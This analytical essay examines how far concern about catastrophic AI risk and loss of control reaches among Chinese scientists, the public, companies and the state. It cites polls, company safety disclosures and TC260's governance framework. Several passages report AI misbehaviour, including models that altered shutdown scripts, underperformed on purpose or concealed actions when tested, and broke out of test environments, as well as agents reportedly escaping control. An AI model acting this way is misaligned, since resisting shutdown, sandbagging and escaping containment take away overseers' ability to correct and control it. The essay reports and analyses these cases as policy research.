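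The views of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), are harder to classify. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the blog Logogram, follows them over a decade. In 2015 Huang hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but was unsure whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". Huang signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and the Beijing statement a year later. By 2025 Huang preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing down work on AI, comparing this to building stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and calls this the "AI-45° Law" after the line it would make on a graph. Zeng, Huang and Zhou all accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but their views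 imply quite different answers to whether anyone should stop building it.

Even the phrase "loss of control" can mean different things. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are. But in a 2022 speech Zhang said that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, apparently meaning that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. Those are engineering problems and don't imply catastrophe. In the same speech Zhang dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, which the London signatories now treat as serious.

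Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, is more sceptical of the whole framing. Writing for the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that scientists can measure the dangers of nuclear weapons, such as blast yield and fallout, but nobody can establish whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else. Dong thinks this uncertainty lets countries choose the risks that suit them. In Dong's view, American talk of "existential risks" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes their developers look like essential partners in controlling the danger.

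Dong is right that nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AI the way physicists measure the yield of a bomb. But the risk may still be large, so this is a reason for uncertainty rather than optimism. The argument about American interests explains why some people might promote the idea of existential risk, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. It also doesn't explain well why Yao and Zeng would promote the idea, since neither has an obvious reason to promote Silicon Valley.

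Many of the signatories are also hopeful about AI. *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends"), a paper from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, says ChatGPT showed the way to AGI and lists AI systems that improve their own next version among the coming trends. Zhang also signed the Beijing statement, which forbids such improvement without human approval. That forecast is compatible with the statement only if people keep the power to refuse approval.

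### How much the signatures prove

The statements and speeches show that scientists in China do discuss AI risks. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, was therefore wrong when he told Congress in 2025 that there was probably "no parallel conversation" there. The statements and speeches are much weaker evidence of how common the concern is. According to IDAIS's lists, 25 people based in China signed at least one of the first four statements, and only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four. People who find the subject far-fetched are unlikely to attend such a meeting, and they have no equivalent statement to sign. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

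The signatures also don't show how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is. The statements use "may" and "could" for the gravest outcomes and give no probabilities, so a scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 40% could both sign. Chinese and Western scientists signed the same statements, so their signatures don't show which group is more worried. The wording is a compromise, and may be weaker or stronger than a given signatory would have chosen alone.

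*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects remarks that are mostly in Chinese, many of them from speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This is a good reason to doubt that the Chinese signatories are telling foreigners what they want to hear. According to the essay, though, some experts may discuss safety partly to look far-sighted, and few will openly contradict the party. Money may matter as well. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, and the company's chief executive signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements.

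The work of the signatories' institutions is better evidence of conviction than the signatures, and that record is mixed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers signed in Venice and Shanghai, produces some of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. BAAI's chairman, founding chairman and director all signed in Beijing, but the academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

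No one seems to have published a survey comparing how likely randomly selected AI researchers in China and elsewhere think a catastrophe is. Such a survey could largely answer whether Yao's view is typical of Chinese AI researchers or held by a small, prominent minority, which nobody knows at present.

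## How far concern reaches in China

The signatures of 25 people in China on the IDAIS statements don't show that anyone else there shares their worry about catastrophic risk. The most detailed English-language evidence on the public, companies and the state probably comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that publishes the "State of AI Safety in China" reports. The first edition came out in October 2023, and others followed in May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. A newsletter covers developments between editions.

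For the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) gathered government documents, technical papers, company publications, experts' remarks and opinion polls, and had outside collaborators review the drafts. For the chapter on research, they collected papers on large-model safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They counted a research group as "key" if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three such papers. The number of Chinese safety papers they found rose from an average of 6 a month to nearly 15 within about a year, but this doesn't show what share of Chinese AI research goes into safety.

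Concordia AI also works in the field it describes. It advises on policy, trains researchers and has held a post on the safety committee of China's government-backed AI industry alliance. It takes no money from governments or political groups, but it discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says this work was unrelated to the report. Because Concordia AI exists to build up AI safety in China, it has some reason to report that the field is growing there. Still, Zhou and colleagues include many unflattering findings, especially about companies.

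### The public

Zhou and colleagues call Chinese polls on AI "of limited quality". None had a fully representative sample, and the polls that asked about the gravest risks were not representative at all. They tentatively conclude that people in China seem to see more benefit than risk in AI, and to think that it could cause human extinction but that the risks can be controlled. If so, Chinese optimism may come more from confidence that somebody will control AI than from a belief that AI is harmless.

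Zhou and colleagues found only one relevant new poll in the six months before their report. The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, ran it in March 2024, and 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. Over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. The Paper didn't make clear what "loss of control" meant or ask them to weigh the danger against the benefits.

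American pollsters had asked about catastrophe a year earlier. YouGov asked people in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and Reuters and Ipsos asked in May 2023 whether AI poses a risk to humanity's future.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Paper, China, March 2024 | AI's development might lead to loss of control | 63% agreed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States, May 2023 | AI poses a risk to humanity's future | 61% agreed |
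| YouGov, United States, April 2023 | AI might end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

The first two results are almost the same, although China and the United States were 44 points apart on the net-benefit question in 2024. The polls can't establish that the two publics fear catastrophe equally and disagree only about products. "Loss of control" could mean human extinction to one respondent and a misbehaving chatbot to another, and people can agree that something "might" happen without thinking it likely. The two American results are only weeks apart but differ by 15 points, so the wording alone could hide or create a large difference between countries.

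Corvino and Li asked about extinction more directly in a 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which they posted on the forum LessWrong. The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and pandemics, but about 85% wanted the government to regulate AI. Because the ranking was relative, a student who put AI last could still have thought the chance of extinction from it far too high, and could also have agreed with The Paper's statement.

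All of these polls predate the summer of 2026, when The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents and a Chinese model's escape from a British test environment. Opinion in either country could have changed a lot since then.

### Companies

Chinese companies disclosed very little about catastrophic risk in 2024. Zhou and colleagues examined what the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had published about their latest models. All three described efforts to make models follow people's intentions or avoid toxic content, but none reported tests for more serious dangers. DeepSeek said its ultimate objective was alignment with human values, but its technical paper contained no safety benchmark results. Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of its technical staff for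 large models worked on ethics, but outsiders couldn't verify this figure.

Some Chinese companies have also signed safety pledges. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge, though DeepSeek was absent from its second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

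The latest figure on disclosure is lower than these promises might suggest. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke doesn't name the analysis or state outright that the releases were all Chinese, though the column's argument implies that they all were.

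The 3.6% counts releases, not companies, so a developer that publishes one thorough report and then releases ten small variants of the same model would score badly. The period also starts in 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere. The figure shows that publishing a safety report has been unusual, but it's a poor guide to how developers treat their most powerful models today.

Several Chinese AI companies changed course in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of the most serious risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu conducted security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of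 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a bigger sacrifice than publishing a document.

Publication is also an imperfect measure of concern. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for catastrophic risks without releasing the results, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an essay by Channing Lee for an American think tank that studies technological competition. Lee argues that Chinese developers worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation can threaten their business now. That would explain why companies with able safety researchers published so little about more distant dangers.

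Western developers publish more, but what they publish is not always very effective. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller safety frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

Outside testing can fill part of the gap. Concordia AI runs a platform that tests models from 15 leading Chinese and Western developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that by May 2026 developers were improving their safeguards against misuse, while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August,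 the newsletter reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

### The state

Chinese officials talked about human control of AI before the recent models existed. At the British AI summit in November 2023, Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI to remain under human control, and China signed the summit's declaration. Zhou and colleagues report that Premier Li Qiang discussed "red lines" against existential risks when answering a question at Davos in January 2024.

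The first AI Safety Governance Framework gave a more detailed account in September 2024. It was written by TC260, a technical standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The framework says it is impossible to rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

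Not all official bodies treated the danger as urgent. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control. But it ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the event unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. CAICT considered other problems more pressing, though we can't tell from a ranking based on likelihood how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. It has since added risks from the most advanced models to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

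China's leaders voiced concern about AI more explicitly in the summer of 2026. In June, Li Qiang warned at a conference in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so the quoted wording may not be exact. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI gives.

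Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi had raised the risk at a meeting of the party leadership in January, but he was speaking about future technologies in general. The July speech was public, and officials and companies in China study such speeches for guidance.

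TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, lists research institutes and companies among those who helped to write it. Earlier versions had mostly described what a future AI might do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes what developers and researchers have already reported:

- After users told them to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
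- Some models that detected a test performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some models broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 treats these as faults in today's models, separate from the larger possibility that AI escapes human control. But it connects the two in its preface, warning that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed human foresight and control. It also calls for research into shared rules for handling "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). Its examples of faults closely resemble what the IDAIS signatories had described in Shanghai a year earlier, so by 2026 concern about such behaviour had clearly reached the people who draft China's technical standards.

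The framework is non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the 2025 version, argues that the CAC has not rushed into binding new laws and instead keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. Carnegie Endowment expects the framework to preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Some firmer rules already exist for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Guidelines that the CAC issued with other bodies in May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

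Beijing's concern about AI has not led it to support a slowdown. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same framework. When the head of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) explains that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government can consistently want strict control over AI systems and reject a pause, especially one proposed by a foreign competitor. But a government with that position would struggle to accept the strongest version of the scientists' warning, that nobody yet knows how to control the systems companies are racing to build.

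### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up government institutes to test advanced AI. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. "Network" is also a more accurate description, because the body links existing institutions and has no regulatory powers over companies.

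So far, the association has mainly given foreign governments and researchers a Chinese body to talk to and brought Chinese experts together. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI lists the session among the conference's main developments. The Carnegie Endowment sees the association's creation as evidence that China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

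The association's future importance is uncertain because it may have to share the role of representing China abroad. In July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, also based in Shanghai, which is meant to attract other governments. TC260 names the new organisation in its framework as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety.

### What "safety" means

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may be promising to prevent human extinction, stop hackers or keep forbidden political content off the internet. Counting how often the word appears in official documents would therefore greatly exaggerate concern about catastrophe. Zhou and colleagues translate the term as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

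China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that scientists and officials are right to discuss catastrophic risks with China. But it argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Under the state's idea of safety, a system that reliably censors its users may count as safe.

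A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports that reading. Chen set out six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, where one danger is that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen's remedies included stronger party leadership and tighter control of online information. SCSP concludes from this and other evidence that China's main debate is about control and speed. The state wants AI adopted very quickly, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, as long as the party keeps control of information and social order. Lee does find a community in China concerned with catastrophic risk, but thinks it has much less power than the security and industrial ministries.

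Even "human control" is ambiguous. Arcesati notes that "controllability" (可控) in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控), the term Xi used in a July speech, more probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. But Arcesati thinks it unclear whether the leadership fears misalignment as foreign safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power.

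TC260's framework contains evidence for both readings, sometimes on the same page. It warns that attackers could get models to produce "illegal information", which in China includes forbidden political speech, and that models may deceive their testers. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, although a chip shortage isn't a danger posed by AI itself. Political control can explain the items on illegal information and export controls. It doesn't explain why the framework describes models that underperform on purpose or disable their own shutdown scripts, behaviours that have little to do with censorship. Those descriptions are the best reason to think Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment are right that concern is growing.

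The bid for influence is harder to separate from sincere concern. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while those models lagged behind. Now that the models are approaching the best American ones, Lu argues, China has to address international worries if it wants to be a credible leader. TC260 published its framework in Chinese and English together, so it evidently wanted foreign readers. But more capable models are also more dangerous, so the timing fits a government that has become more worried as well as one that wants influence.

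China's domestic rules would be better evidence of concern than its speeches. Lu calls the current requirements on the underlying models modest. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers can publish. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to use. If that law requires developers to test whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its testers, and lets regulators block a model that fails, the concern will be hard to dismiss as censorship or diplomacy.
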